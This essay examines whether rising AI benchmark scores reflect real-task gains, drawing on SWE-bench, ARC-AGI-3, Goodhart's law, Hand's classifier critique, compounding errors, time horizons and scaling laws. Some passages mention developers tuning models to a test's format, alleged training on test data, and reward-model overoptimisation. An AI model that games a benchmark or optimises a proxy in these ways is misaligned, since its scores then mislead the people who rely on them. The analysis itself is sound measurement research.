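# Do Better Benchmark Scores Mean Better Performance on Real Tasks?

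## What a benchmark score measures, and what diminishing returns can mean

In artificial intelligence, a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers and companies use to compare AI systems. The tasks may be exam questions in chemistry or law, puzzles, programming jobs, or chores on a simulated office computer. Developers publish scores when they release a model, buyers look at them before choosing one, and governments and forecasters use them to judge how fast the technology is moving. Most of these people are interested in the *underlying task*, the real activity or ability that the benchmark stands for, such as repairing software or giving sound legal advice.

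Benchmark scores can climb very fast. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, puts an AI system into small grid-based games without telling it the rules or the goal. The score depends on how few actions the system needs compared with a person who is also new to the game. The best verified score rose from 0.51% at launch to 7.78% in July (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*). By early September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7% (ARC Prize, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, has since scored 100%, though only with a special test setup (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*). How much of such a rise shows up in work people want done is a separate question, which depends first on what the score measures.

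### From a bug report to a percentage

SWE-bench, a well-known programming benchmark, takes its tasks from real software projects. To build it, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) collected about 90,000 pull requests (proposed changes to a program's code) from 12 popular open-source projects. They kept the ones that the projects had accepted, that resolved a reported issue and that changed the project's tests. They then ran those tests before and after each change and kept only the changes that made at least one failing test pass, which left 2,294 tasks.

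In each task, the model receives the text of an issue, usually a bug report or a feature request, and a copy of the codebase as it stood before the human fix. The issue averages 195 words and the codebase 438,000 lines. The model has to find the code that needs changing and write a patch, a file listing the lines to change. The human patches changed about 33 lines on average. A program then applies the model's patch and runs tests that the model has not seen. At least one test checks the fix, and a median of 51 more check that the patch has not broken anything that worked before. The issue counts as resolved if every test passes, and the benchmark score is the percentage of issues resolved.

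In October 2023 the best model, Claude 2, scored 1.96% on SWE-bench. By February 2026 the top score on SWE-bench Verified, a subset of issues checked by hand, was 76.8%, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*.

A score of 76.8% is the share of the benchmark's old issues for which a system wrote a patch that passed the benchmark's tests. A project's maintainers might still reject some of those patches as clumsy or hard to read. The tests might also check the wrong thing, as auditors of SWE-bench have complained.

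When a model works as an agent, using tools over many steps, its score also depends on its scaffold, the software that gives it tools, memory and instructions. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports tripling GPT-5.6 Sol's score by changing two settings so that the model kept its earlier reasoning and could condense a long history. Some of the rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores since the spring may therefore reflect better scaffolds, and a fair comparison over time has to hold the scaffold fixed or count it as part of the system.

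### The chain from effort to value

Developers who put compute (the amount of calculation used to train or run a model), data and money into a model want more than a higher score on a set of old bug reports. They hope that this effort will raise the score, that the higher score will reflect greater ability, that greater ability will bring more success on the underlying task, and that the added success will be valuable to someone.

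People reason from a score in this order, but the causal order is slightly different. Training raises ability, which then raises both the score and success at the real work. Developers can also raise the score directly, for instance by drilling a model on the format of one test, in which case its ability and its success at the real work may not improve.

More effort does not always raise a model's score, even on the benchmark itself. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) reports costs for FrontierCode 2.0, a coding benchmark on which a patch should be good enough to merge into a real project. Claude Fable 5.2 cost $6.72 per task at the "High" effort setting and $44.70 at the top setting, where it scored lower than at the setting just below.

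A benchmark can also become *saturated*, meaning that it no longer separates the best systems, usually because scores are near the maximum. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) compares the difference between the best and fifth-best scores with the uncertainty that comes from having a limited number of questions. It counts a benchmark as saturated if the difference is within that uncertainty and the scores are close to the apparent ceiling. If the top models are bunched together well below the ceiling, it calls this stagnation, which a new kind of model may end. By this index, 29 of 60 language benchmarks showed saturation.

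A benchmark can become outdated quickly. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) assembled 2,500 expert questions for *Humanity's Last Exam* because models had passed 90% on MMLU, an older exam-style test. The best score on the new exam rose from under 10% to 38.3% within a year, according to Stanford HAI. In October 2026, the independent evaluation firm Artificial Analysis listed the original version under "Legacy" in its test list, *Intelligence Benchmarking*.

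When a model's score is close to a benchmark's maximum, extra effort can add only a few points, however much the model's ability improves. A flat score there is therefore weak evidence that ability has stopped improving. It can also be good news, because if the test was valid, as Akhtar and colleagues remark, saturation means that the task is more or less solved.

The next step, from score to ability, raises the question of whether the test is valid. *Construct validity*, a term from psychology, is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that an ability such as mathematical reasoning is a "construct", which nobody can measure directly the way they can measure a person's height. The evidence has to be indirect. For example, scores on several tests of mathematical reasoning should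 rise and fall together, and should track each other more closely than they track scores on tests of something else.

A reasonable-looking benchmark can fail to predict how a model will do on slightly different problems. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) gives the example of a benchmark that reuses problems from AIME, a mathematics contest that bans calculators and so uses numbers that are easy to handle on paper. A model's success on those problems would not predict how well it handles large numbers. Of the 445 benchmark papers reviewed, 53.4% offered some evidence of construct validity, and fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. The review ends with 2024, before many of the more work-like benchmarks appeared, so the share using complete real-world tasks has probably risen.

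*Contamination* is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. A contaminated model can answer from memory, in which case its score overstates how well it would do on new questions. SWE-bench is vulnerable to contamination because the human-written fixes are public. Jimenez and colleagues compared performance on issues from before and after the start of 2023 and found little difference for most models of that time. This is reassuring about those models, but the comparison doesn't cover later ones.

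A score can also become a poor measure of ability even without a leak. *Goodhart's law*, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure tends to stop measuring well once people use it as a target. A developer who tests many variants of a model and publishes the highest-scoring one has selected partly for luck and partly for quirks that suit the test. In 2025, critics accused Meta of using specialised variants of its Llama 4 model to improve its leaderboard ranking, and suggested it may also have trained on test data. Meta disputed this, according to Stanford HAI.

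Even if the ability is real, it may not lead to success on the underlying task, where nobody provides a clearly written issue and a mistake may go unnoticed for months. The value of that success also need not rise in proportion. A company whose engineers already can't keep up with reviewing patches gains little from twice as many. But a small improvement in reliability might be worth a great deal if it lets the company stop checking every answer.

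### Three claims under one name

Because the chain has several links, people who say that AI shows "diminishing returns" can mean quite different things:

- Each unit of effort buys fewer points on the benchmark.
- Each point on the benchmark buys less improvement on the underlying task.
- Each unit of effort buys less improvement on the underlying task.

The middle claim is about *pass-through*, the points gained on the underlying task for each point gained on the benchmark. Suppose that tenfold effort lifts a benchmark score from 80 to 90 and real success from 40% to 44%. Ten points on the test came with four points of real success, so the pass-through is 4 ÷ 10 = 0.4. In general, if E is effort, S the benchmark score and R the rate of real success,

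ΔR/ΔE = (ΔS/ΔE) × (ΔR/ΔS).

In words, real improvement per unit of effort equals points per unit of effort times pass-through.

A ratio of 0.4 from a single step can't show whether returns are diminishing, because that depends on how the step compares with the one before it. The invented cases below all end with the same step, from 80 to 90 on the test and from 40% to 44% on real tasks, and differ only in what came earlier. Effort rises from 1 unit to 10 and then to 100, and each tenfold increase counts as one step.

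| Case | Benchmark score | Real success (%) | Score points per step | Pass-through | Real gain per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60, 80, 90 | 32, 40, 44 | 20, then 10 | 0.4, then 0.4 | 8, then 4 |
| B | 70, 80, 90 | 32, 40, 44 | 10, then 10 | 0.8, then 0.4 | 8, then 4 |
| C | 60, 80, 90 | 36, 40, 44 | 20, then 10 | 0.2, then 0.4 | 4, then 4 |
| D | 75, 80, 90 | 36, 40, 44 | 5, then 10 | 0.8, then 0.4 | 4, then 4 |

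In case A, the score and real success both rise more slowly than before, so anyone watching the benchmark gets the trend right. Sceptics about benchmarks worry about case B, in which the score climbs as steadily as ever but real success improves only half as fast. In case C, the score flattens while real success rises exactly as before, so an observer might wrongly announce that progress had stalled. In case D, each point represents half as much real improvement as it used to, but the score rises twice as fast, so real progress stays steady.

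So none of the three claims alone implies another. But if points per step and pass-through both fall, real gain per step must fall too, because it is their product. Evidence for one claim is not by itself evidence for another, and people arguing about AI progress often switch between them without saying so.

Returns in Cases C and D look steady only because the table counts effort in tenfold steps. The first step takes 9 extra units of effort and the second takes 90, so the same four-point gain in real success takes ten times as much effort. A claim that returns are diminishing, or that they aren't, is therefore ambiguous unless it is clear whether they are measured per unit of effort or per tenfold increase in effort.

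### Level gap and trend gap

Two other quantities are easy to confuse. The *level gap* is the difference between a benchmark score and success on the real task at one time. In all four cases, it is 40 points after the first step (80 against 40) and 46 after the second (90 against 44). The *trend gap* is the difference between how fast the score rises and how fast success on the real task rises. Over the second step, the score rises 10 points and success rises 4, so the trend gap is 6 points.

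A level gap alone does not show that scores are rising faster than real success. If pass-through is 1, the trend gap is zero and the level gap stays the same, however wide it is. Showing a trend gap requires measuring both the score and real success at two or more points in time.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) provides a clear recent example of a level gap. It tested 18 models on elementary questions, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. On a single try, the top five models were right 96% to 98% of the time. When a model had to succeed consistently, across repeated attempts and closely related versions of a question, their average fell to 85.8%. Part of this drop is arithmetic, since a model that is right 97% of the time will get four independent questions all right only about 89% of the time. For a user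 who needs dependable answers, the lower figure is the relevant one. But both figures date from November 2026, so they don't show whether the gap has been narrowing or widening.

Coding results from June 2026 allow something closer to a comparison of trends. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder relative of SWE-bench, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 58.6% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 80.3%, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Releases Claude ‘Fable 5’ Publicly, Keeps Mythos 5 for Select Partners*. On an earlier version of FrontierCode, which applies stricter production standards, they scored 5.7% and 29.3%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. If FrontierCode stands in for real success, the gap between benchmark score and real success is about 53 points for GPT-5.5 and 51 for Claude Fable 5. But Claude Fable 5's lead of 21.7 points on SWE-bench Pro corresponds to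 a lead of 23.6 points on FrontierCode, a pass-through of about 1.1.

This comparison is only indicative, because the two benchmarks use different tasks, FrontierCode is itself a test, and a pair of models from rival companies is a poor substitute for one measurement repeated over time. Which benchmark shows the larger gain also depends on how the gain is measured. In percentage points, the two gains are nearly equal. As a ratio, the gain is much larger on FrontierCode, where the score rose fivefold, compared with about a third on SWE-bench Pro. Measured by failures removed, the gain is larger on SWE-bench Pro, where the stronger model had less than half as many failures, compared with only a quarter fewer on FrontierCode. Fable 5.2's November score of 49.1% on FrontierCode cannot simply be added to the series, because the benchmark had moved to version 2.0 by then.

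## Theoretical arguments for and against diminishing returns

Theoretical arguments about diminishing returns start from an assumption about how benchmark scores relate to ability and to performance on real tasks. That assumption implies whether, as scores rise, each further point should bring a smaller, equal or larger improvement on real tasks.

### Small gains in a changing world

The statistician David Hand made a case for diminishing returns long before today's AI models. His subject was classifiers, programs that sort cases into classes, such as loan applicants who will repay and applicants who will default. A developer builds a classifier from past cases with known outcomes and then applies it to new ones. Hand (2006), in *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress*, argued in four steps that much of the apparent progress in this field was illusory:

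1. Simple methods capture most of the attainable accuracy, so later methods can add only a little.
2. The cases that a classifier meets in use differ from the cases its developer built it on.
3. The labels, the definitions of the classes and the measure of success often fail to match what the user needs.
4. Published comparisons tend to favour new methods, and researchers who keep reusing the same data sets end up fitting their methods to them.

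If the errors from steps 2 to 4 are larger than the gains remaining after step 1, a lead in the laboratory may make no difference in practice. Step 1 concerns points per unit of effort, and the other steps concern pass-through.

The gains come early partly because sources of information overlap. Suppose several measurements each have a correlation of 0.5 with the outcome. If they are uncorrelated with each other, each explains another 25% of the variation, and four explain all of it. If they have a correlation of 0.9 with each other, the first still explains 25%, but the second adds only about 1.3 percentage points because it mostly repeats the first.

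Hand also looked at ten randomly chosen data sets. For each, he compared the error rates from always guessing the most common class and from linear discriminant analysis (a simple method from 1936) with the lowest error rate he could find in the literature. On the Segmentation data set, these were 76%, 8.3% and 1.4%. Linear discriminant analysis therefore achieved (76 − 8.3) ÷ (76 − 1.4), or about 91%, of the best method's improvement over guessing. Across the ten data sets, this share ranged from 85% to 100%.

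To show the effect of changing conditions, Hand used records of personal loans that a major British bank made between 1993 and 1997. He built a simple linear classifier and a more flexible decision tree from 2,500 early customers, and applied both to later ones. The tree did better at first, but its advantage was fading by about the 40,000th customer. Because the loans ran for two years, the bank would not have had full outcomes for its first 5,000 customers until roughly then. The tree's advantage would therefore already have been fading when the bank started using it.

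Wrong labels can also cause problems. If 5% of the cases in each class carry the other class's label, a case with true odds of 9 to 1 appears to have odds of about 6 to 1. This doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know which class is more likely, but it would stop a lender who requires odds of at least 8 to 1 from acting. Class definitions may also be arbitrary. A bank that counts three months of missed payments as a default might later prefer four.

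*Statistical Science* published several replies alongside Hand's article. In one of them, *Comment*, Friedman (2006) accepted most of Hand's premises but not his conclusion. In more than half of the ten examples, the old method made at least 45% more errors than the best one, and on Segmentation it made nearly six times as many. A post office whose zip-code reader makes twice as many errors pays twice as much to handle misdirected mail. Friedman also doubted that older methods withstand change better, since developers can stop most modern methods from fitting the data too closely.

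In *Rejoinder*, Hand (2006) conceded the zip-code example, where conditions are fairly stable, and compared the dispute to seeing a glass as half empty or half full. But where conditions change quickly, he would not put much trust even in a tenfold cut in the error rate, from 0.001 to 0.0001, because a slight change in conditions could outweigh the improvement.

Others questioned whether early gains are always the largest. Holte (2006), in *Elaboration on Two Points*, agreed that they often are, but in four of the 15 data sets in his table, the second level of a decision tree added more accuracy than the first. On one of them, accuracy rose from 52.2% with no tree to 66.1% with one level and 86.9% with two. Stine (2006), in *Comment*, invented four measurements whose errors cancel only in the sum of all four. The first explains 3% of the variation, the first two explain 11%, the first three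 explain 24% and all four explain 100%. Stine argued that invented examples can support any view, so the evidence has to come from real applications.

Credit scoring, one such application, supports Hand's argument. Gayler, who worked in the industry, reported in *Comment* (2006) that the oldest data behind a model are commonly three years old when a lender starts using the model, and that the lender may then keep it for another three. Lenders mostly stuck with simple models even though a small gain in accuracy would have been worth a lot of money. *Statistical Learning under Heterogeneous Distribution Shift* (2023) adds some experimental support, because its models coped better with shifts in simple features of the data than with shifts in complex ones.

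Hand's argument is therefore most convincing for small leads in fast-changing fields, such as a one-point lead at the top of a leaderboard. It is less convincing for the rise from about 2% on SWE-bench to about 77% on its hand-checked subset, because the later gains were large.

### Luck, selection and tuning

A score can mislead even if nothing in the world changes. Write a model's score as M = A + N, where A is its true ability, in points on the test, and N is noise, meaning everything else that moves the score. Suppose that A and N are independent and normally distributed, and that N averages zero. For a group of models with average score μ, the expected ability of a model that scores m is then

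E[A | M = m] = μ + (m − μ) × Var(A) ÷ (Var(A) + Var(N)).

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a general form of this equation. If ability and noise vary equally, the fraction is one half, so a one-point lead in score means an expected lead of half a point in ability. For example, in a group that averages 60, a model that scores 80 has an expected ability of 70, and a model that scores 81 has an expected ability of 70.5.

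Equal variance is only an assumption, and the right discount depends on the models being compared. On a test of 500 questions, a model with a true accuracy of 80% will typically score about 1.8 points above or below that by luck. If the true abilities of the models in the group have a standard deviation of 10 points, the discount on a lead is only about 3%. Among a few top models whose abilities have a standard deviation of 2 points, it is about 44%.

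The discount also stays the same however high the scores go, so the thousandth point of score still corresponds to half a point of ability. Selection of this kind therefore produces a trend gap but not diminishing returns. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this the "regressional" form of Goodhart's law and considers it the easiest to deal with, since anyone who knows the variances can apply the discount.

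*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) extends the result to noise that is correlated with ability. So long as ability varies more than the noise, raising the score cutoff keeps raising the average ability of the models above it, but the correlation between score and ability among those models shrinks towards zero. A leaderboard could therefore correctly place five models above the rest yet be nearly useless for ranking those five.

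All this assumes that very large errors are extremely rare. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that if large errors are common enough, a higher score can indicate worse performance on the real goal. On a benchmark, for example, an extremely high score may be more likely to come from leaked answers than from exceptional ability. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case in which expected performance on the real goal falls to its minimum as the score rises. But they built the example so that large errors go with poor performance, so it shows that this can happen but not how often it does.

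Some experimental evidence suggests that noise isn't the only problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* examines what happens when developers optimise a model against a stand-in for the reward they want. In the experiments, the true reward didn't always rise with the stand-in. It would have if the only problem were independent noise of the kind in the equation.

Tuning to the test differs from selection because the developer changes N directly. If drilling a model on one benchmark's answer format adds 10 points to N and nothing to A, the score rises by 10 points but performance on other work doesn't improve. If 6 of the 10 points had instead come from ability, 60% of the gain would have been real. Returns diminish if developers rely more on tuning as real improvements become harder to find, because a smaller share of each new gain then comes from ability.

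Nobody can tell from the score how much of a gain came from tuning. The line between tuning and learning also isn't sharp. For example, a coding agent that learns from a benchmark to run the tests before submitting a patch has learned something useful for other tasks.

### Progress hidden by a ceiling

The ceiling argument supports the opposite suspicion, that a flattening score understates progress. Psychologists who design exams often assume that the chance of a right answer follows an S-shaped logistic curve. In the simplest version, which *Agent psychometrics* (2026) applies to coding agents, the chance of success on a problem is

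p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − b)),

where θ is the model's ability and b is the problem's difficulty. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses a similar curve for whole benchmarks. Its reasoning is that scores should rise roughly in line with ability until a benchmark becomes too easy, and that scores do tend to trace an S-shape over time and as developers use more compute.

The table shows the formula's results for a benchmark of difficulty 0 and a real task of difficulty 4 as a model's ability rises one unit at a time.

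| Ability | Benchmark score (%) | Real success (%) | Pass-through of the latest step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 2 | – |
| 1 | 73 | 5 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 88 | 12 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 95 | 27 | 2.1 |
| 4 | 98 | 50 | 7.9 |

The same step in ability adds 23 points to the benchmark score in the middle of the range but only 3 near the top, while progress on the harder real task speeds up. Someone who watched only the benchmark would therefore see the most progress when the real gains were smallest, and little progress just as the model became useful. If the real task were even harder, at difficulty 8, the last step would raise success only from 0.7% to 1.8%, so high pass-through near the benchmark's ceiling isn't guaranteed.

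*Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) reports that 67 of 77 models scored above 0.95 on a safety test called Anthropic Red Team. The researchers fitted a logistic model to the individual answers and estimated that the abilities of those 67 models ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. Scores as close as 0.957 and 0.999 could correspond to abilities nearly five units apart.

Ability has no natural unit, however, so whether progress looks "steady" depends partly on the curve used to convert scores into ability. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* points out that multiple-choice tests need an adjustment because a model that guesses among four options will get about 25% right. Ability estimates near the top of the scale also rest on very few errors. If 3% of a benchmark's official answers are wrong, a perfect model will score about 97%, and some of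 the differences above that level will reflect the faulty questions.

### Compounding over many steps

A small gain in accuracy can be worth a great deal in work that takes many steps. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, start with a model that gets each step right with probability p. They assume that p never changes, that errors are independent and that a single error ruins the task. The chance of finishing H steps is then p^H. Setting this equal to 50% gives

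H = ln(0.5) ÷ ln(p).

At 99% accuracy per step, a model finishes tasks of about 69 steps half the time. At 99.9%, it finishes tasks of about 693 steps half the time. A gain of less than one percentage point on a short test therefore makes the tasks it can finish at that rate ten times as long. Task length can keep doubling even as the gains in accuracy per step shrink. Finishing tasks of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 steps half the time requires accuracies per step of about 50%, 71%, 84%, 92% and 96%.

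This is compatible with the scaling laws, which show diminishing returns to compute in how well a model predicts the next word.

The same paper tests whether accuracy per step stays constant. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that assigned a number between −99 and 99 to each of its five-letter words. At each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no outside knowledge or planning. Nearly all the models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% within 15 turns when it had to answer without writing out its reasoning. A model with a constant 99% accuracy per step would have taken about 69 turns to fall below 50%. Larger models lasted longer, as the argument predicts, but accuracy per step declined as the task went on.

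To find out why, the researchers replaced the record of the model's earlier answers with one that contained a chosen share of errors. More errors in the record led to more errors at turn 100. They call this effect *self-conditioning*, and larger models showed it too. But the accuracy of the Qwen3 thinking models, which reason at length before they answer, held steady even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong.

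Thinking also greatly increased the number of steps that models could do in a single turn. At an 80% accuracy threshold, GPT-5 managed 2,176 additions and Claude 4 Sonnet managed 432, while several large models that answered directly couldn't do more than six. These were the leading models of 2025, so the figures mainly show how large the differences between models can be.

Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that adding up numbers is very different from running a project. They also examined failed attempts at more realistic agent tasks, and judged that between 20% and 48% of the failures, depending on the benchmark, resembled self-conditioning. Contrary to their results, *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) finds that thinking models also do worse after earlier mistakes. But it compares naturally occurring errors, and a hard problem will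 produce both early and late ones. Sinha and colleagues inserted the errors themselves, which gives better evidence of cause, though only on a single artificial task.

Assuming that errors are independent can overestimate or underestimate the chance of success on long tasks. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) fits a formula in which each position in a long output makes errors more likely. If the error rate starts at 0.1% and grows by 1% with each unit of length, the chance of a perfect output of length 300 is about 0.3%, compared with 74% if errors were independent. *The Architecture of Errors* (2026) argues that only 5% to 10% of the tokens (word fragments) in an answer depend on distant context, so long outputs contain far fewer chances to go wrong than their length suggests. Agents can also notice and repair their mistakes. An agent that makes an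 error on 1% of steps but fixes nine in ten of them in time does as well as one with 99.9% accuracy.

### Evidence from tasks of different lengths

The research organisation METR has measured the *time horizons* of AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human would take, that it completes with a given probability. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that METR's results fitted well with a constant chance of failure for each minute a human would need. Under that rule, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. A model with a 50% horizon of one hour could do tasks of about 20 minutes at 80% reliability, but only tasks of less than a minute at 99%.

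METR's paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports that 80% horizons are four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. Under Ord's rule, they would be only about three times shorter. After a reanalysis by Hamilton (2026), Ord changed his mind and concluded that the failure rate probably declines as a task goes on.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that curves of this kind can't establish such a decline, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve. For example, if half of the tasks have a half-life of 10 minutes and the other half 100 minutes, each with a constant failure rate, overall success is 50% at about 26 minutes. At 104 minutes, a single constant rate across all tasks would give 6%, but the mixture gives 24%, because nearly all the remaining successes are on the easier tasks.

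Repeated attempts at the same task can help separate the two explanations. When Zhao applied this idea to an earlier release of METR's data, the results for five leading models suggested that the failure rate rises during a task. In a later release, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times. The method relies on several assumptions that the data can't confirm, including that a long task behaves like a short one that continues for longer.

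How the failure rate changes during a task affects how strongly gains compound. On the curves Hamilton fitted, halving the failure rate throughout a task multiplies the 50% horizon by 2^(1/k), where k describes how the rate changes. If the rate is constant, k is 1 and the horizon doubles. The horizon grows by a factor of 2.7 if the rate falls with k = 0.7, and by a factor of 1.4 if it rises with k = 2.

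### Work that needs every part to be right

A similar calculation applies to jobs with many requirements, even if they don't come in sequence. Work that meets most of the requirements can still fail as a whole. For example, a legal contract with one disastrous clause is a bad contract even if its other nine clauses are sound. If a model meets each of ten requirements independently with probability p, its chance of meeting all ten is p^10.

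| Each requirement met (%) | Complete success (%) |
|---|---|
| 50 | 0.1 |
| 60 | 0.6 |
| 90 | 35 |
| 95 | 60 |
| 99 | 90 |

Some benchmarks give marks for each requirement a model meets, even if it doesn't complete the whole task. If each task has ten independent, equally difficult requirements, raising the score from 50% to 60% increases the share of tasks fully completed by only half a percentage point, while raising it from 95% to 99% increases that share by about 31 points. Real success may therefore lag far behind the benchmark score for a long time, then rise faster than the score.

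The assumption of independence matters a great deal here too. If a model meets each requirement 90% of the time but its failures all fall on the same few jobs, it fully succeeds on 90% of all jobs, and a further point on the benchmark adds about one point of real success. If no two failures fall on the same job, every job could have exactly one flaw, and the model would fully succeed on none of them.

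Hand and the team of Sinha and colleagues draw opposite conclusions from a large cut in an already small error rate. Their disagreement is about whether real use adds errors that the benchmark doesn't contain. If unclear instructions and changing conditions ruin an extra 1% of steps, whatever the model, improving benchmark accuracy from 99% to 99.9% lengthens the feasible task only from about 34 steps to about 63. That is still a large benefit, but it is less than a twofold increase, compared with tenfold without the extra errors.

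### Predictions to check

Testing models on new questions can help distinguish luck from tuning. If independent luck were the only source of error in the old scores, leads should shrink by a constant fraction on the new test, and by less if the original test was long. Gains from tuning to the old questions should disappear. The new test would also need a new format, because a model tuned to the old format would otherwise keep its advantage. If Hand is right, small leads should also vanish sooner than large ones, especially in fields such as consumer lending where people's behaviour changes.

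If a score has flattened only because of a ceiling, newer models should still improve on older ones in harder tests of the same ability. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tests this by dropping the questions that the three best models of the previous half-year all answered correctly and estimating ability from the rest. The method may slightly overstate newer models' improvement, since some of the older models' errors were bad luck. But if newer models also stop improving on the remaining questions, a ceiling is a poor explanation.

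Testing for compounding requires repeated attempts at versions of the same task at several lengths. If errors are independent and equally likely at every step, the success rate at twice the length should be the square of the original rate. A lower rate would suggest that errors lead to more errors, and a higher one that agents recover from them. For jobs with many requirements, researchers can compare the share of requirements met with the share of jobs that are entirely right. A model that meets 95% of requirements should get about 60% of ten-requirement jobs entirely right if its failures are independent. A much higher figure would mean that failures cluster in a few hard jobs, and that further benchmark gains will raise the share of jobs done entirely right less steeply than the compounding argument implies.

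## How scores respond to more computing and money

Researchers have measured how computing and money affect scores more closely than they have measured the later links in the chain. Their most regular results are for how well a model predicts text, which is a simpler measure than a benchmark.

### Prediction error and compute

A language model first learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. The usual measure of its error is the *loss*. If the model gives probability p to the token that comes next, its loss on that token is −ln p, which is 0.69 for a probability of 50% and 2.3 for 10%. Researchers average this over text the model hasn't seen.

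Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that the loss falls along a smooth curve as developers add compute, data or model size. Researchers call this regularity a scaling law. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives a general form:

L(C) = L∞ + A × C^−α.

C is the compute, and L∞ is a floor that more compute can't remove, because text is partly unpredictable. Researchers fit the constants A and α to their results.

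Kaplan and colleagues treated the whole loss as reducible and found an exponent of about 0.05 for compute. Under their formula, halving the loss takes 2^(1/0.05) = 2^20, or about a million, times as much compute.

DeepMind researchers revised this account in 2022 while designing a model called Chinchilla. They found that developers had been building models too large for the amount of training text. They also fitted a formula in which loss falls toward a floor as model size and data grow, with exponents of 0.34 for model size and 0.28 for data. If a developer divides extra compute optimally between the two, the loss above the floor falls roughly as C^−0.15, where C is compute, so halving that part of the loss takes about 90 times as much compute.

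| Increase in compute | Fall in the whole loss, 2020 formula (%) | Fall in the loss above the floor, 2022 formula (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 11 | 30 |
| 100 times | 21 | 51 |
| 1 million times | 50 | 88 |

The two formulas conflict less than they appear to in the columns, because in the later one only the loss above the floor can be reduced, and the floor makes up most of a good model's remaining loss. Under both formulas, each equal reduction in loss takes more compute than the one before.

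The exponent also seems to depend partly on the data. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) predicts it from two statistical properties of a text collection, for the case where data is the limiting factor. The predictions closely matched the results of training small models on two collections. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports similar power laws for models that predict random walks on a graph, which contain no language. A developer with different data may therefore get different returns from added compute.

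### From prediction error to task scores

The loss is an average over all kinds of text, while a benchmark depends on a small part of what the model has learned. A model can lower its loss by predicting recipes and legal boilerplate better without getting any better at chemistry. Scoring also makes the link between loss and benchmark scores less regular. When a test requires every token of an answer to be right, small gains in accuracy on each token compound into a larger gain in the score, and the same happens in jobs with many requirements.

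Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, checked how often task scores follow a predictable curve. They took the results of an earlier project, which had trained models of different sizes on several text collections and tested them on 46 tasks. A score counted as predictable if it closely followed

y = a × e^(cx) + b,

where y is the score and x is the prediction error on a chosen text collection. Only 18 of the 46 tasks, or 39%, passed. On the other 28, scores fell as models improved at prediction, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, varied too noisily or showed no trend.

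The choice of text for measuring the error could reverse a comparison. When Lourie and colleagues measured the error on the C4 text collection, models trained on the RedPajama collection seemed to improve sooner on CoQA, a question-answering test, than models trained on C4, but the order reversed when they measured the error on program code.

They also compared results on ten of the tasks with a second team's. On CommonsenseQA, scores rose and fell in one project but followed a clean curve in the other, which used more answer choices. On BoolQ, the second project found no trend, apparently because its models' prediction errors covered too narrow a range.

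The BoolQ case suggests that some of the irregularity comes from limited experiments. The models were also small by today's standards, with at most a billion parameters (adjustable numbers) in the second project's data. So 39% is a poor estimate of the share of today's benchmarks that scale predictably. But it still shows that scores on a particular test may not scale predictably even when prediction improves smoothly.

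A 2026 follow-up, *Small-Scale Experiments*, accepts that better-chosen metrics remove only some of the irregularity. It relies instead on evidence that models with the same loss and the same training data have similar capabilities, even if they differ in size and design. This is compatible with the findings of Lourie and colleagues, because two models with equal loss can score alike on a test even if scores jump suddenly at some lower loss and nobody could predict the jump from smaller models. Developers also change their training data between generations, so the evidence does not directly apply to comparisons across generations.

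### Spending more on each answer

A developer can also raise scores by using more compute when the model runs, usually by letting it reason for longer. In December 2024, ARC Prize tested a preview of OpenAI's o3 model on the first version of its puzzle benchmark. The model scored 75.7% at the cheaper setting and 87.5% with 172 times as much compute, or about 5 points for each tenfold increase.

Scores often rise roughly in line with the logarithm of cost in this way. In symbols,

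S = a + b × log₁₀(C),

so a fixed gain of g points multiplies the cost by 10^(g/b). At o3's rate, ten more points would have cost about 80 times as much again.

Toby Ord, who proposed the half-life rule for AI agents, argues that developers' charts make this look better than it is. The horizontal axis is usually logarithmic, so a straight line looks like steady progress even though the cost is growing exponentially. Ord makes the same complaint about training, citing the millionfold figure. He adds that a developer pays for training once and can spread the cost over every user, while longer reasoning adds to the cost of every task.

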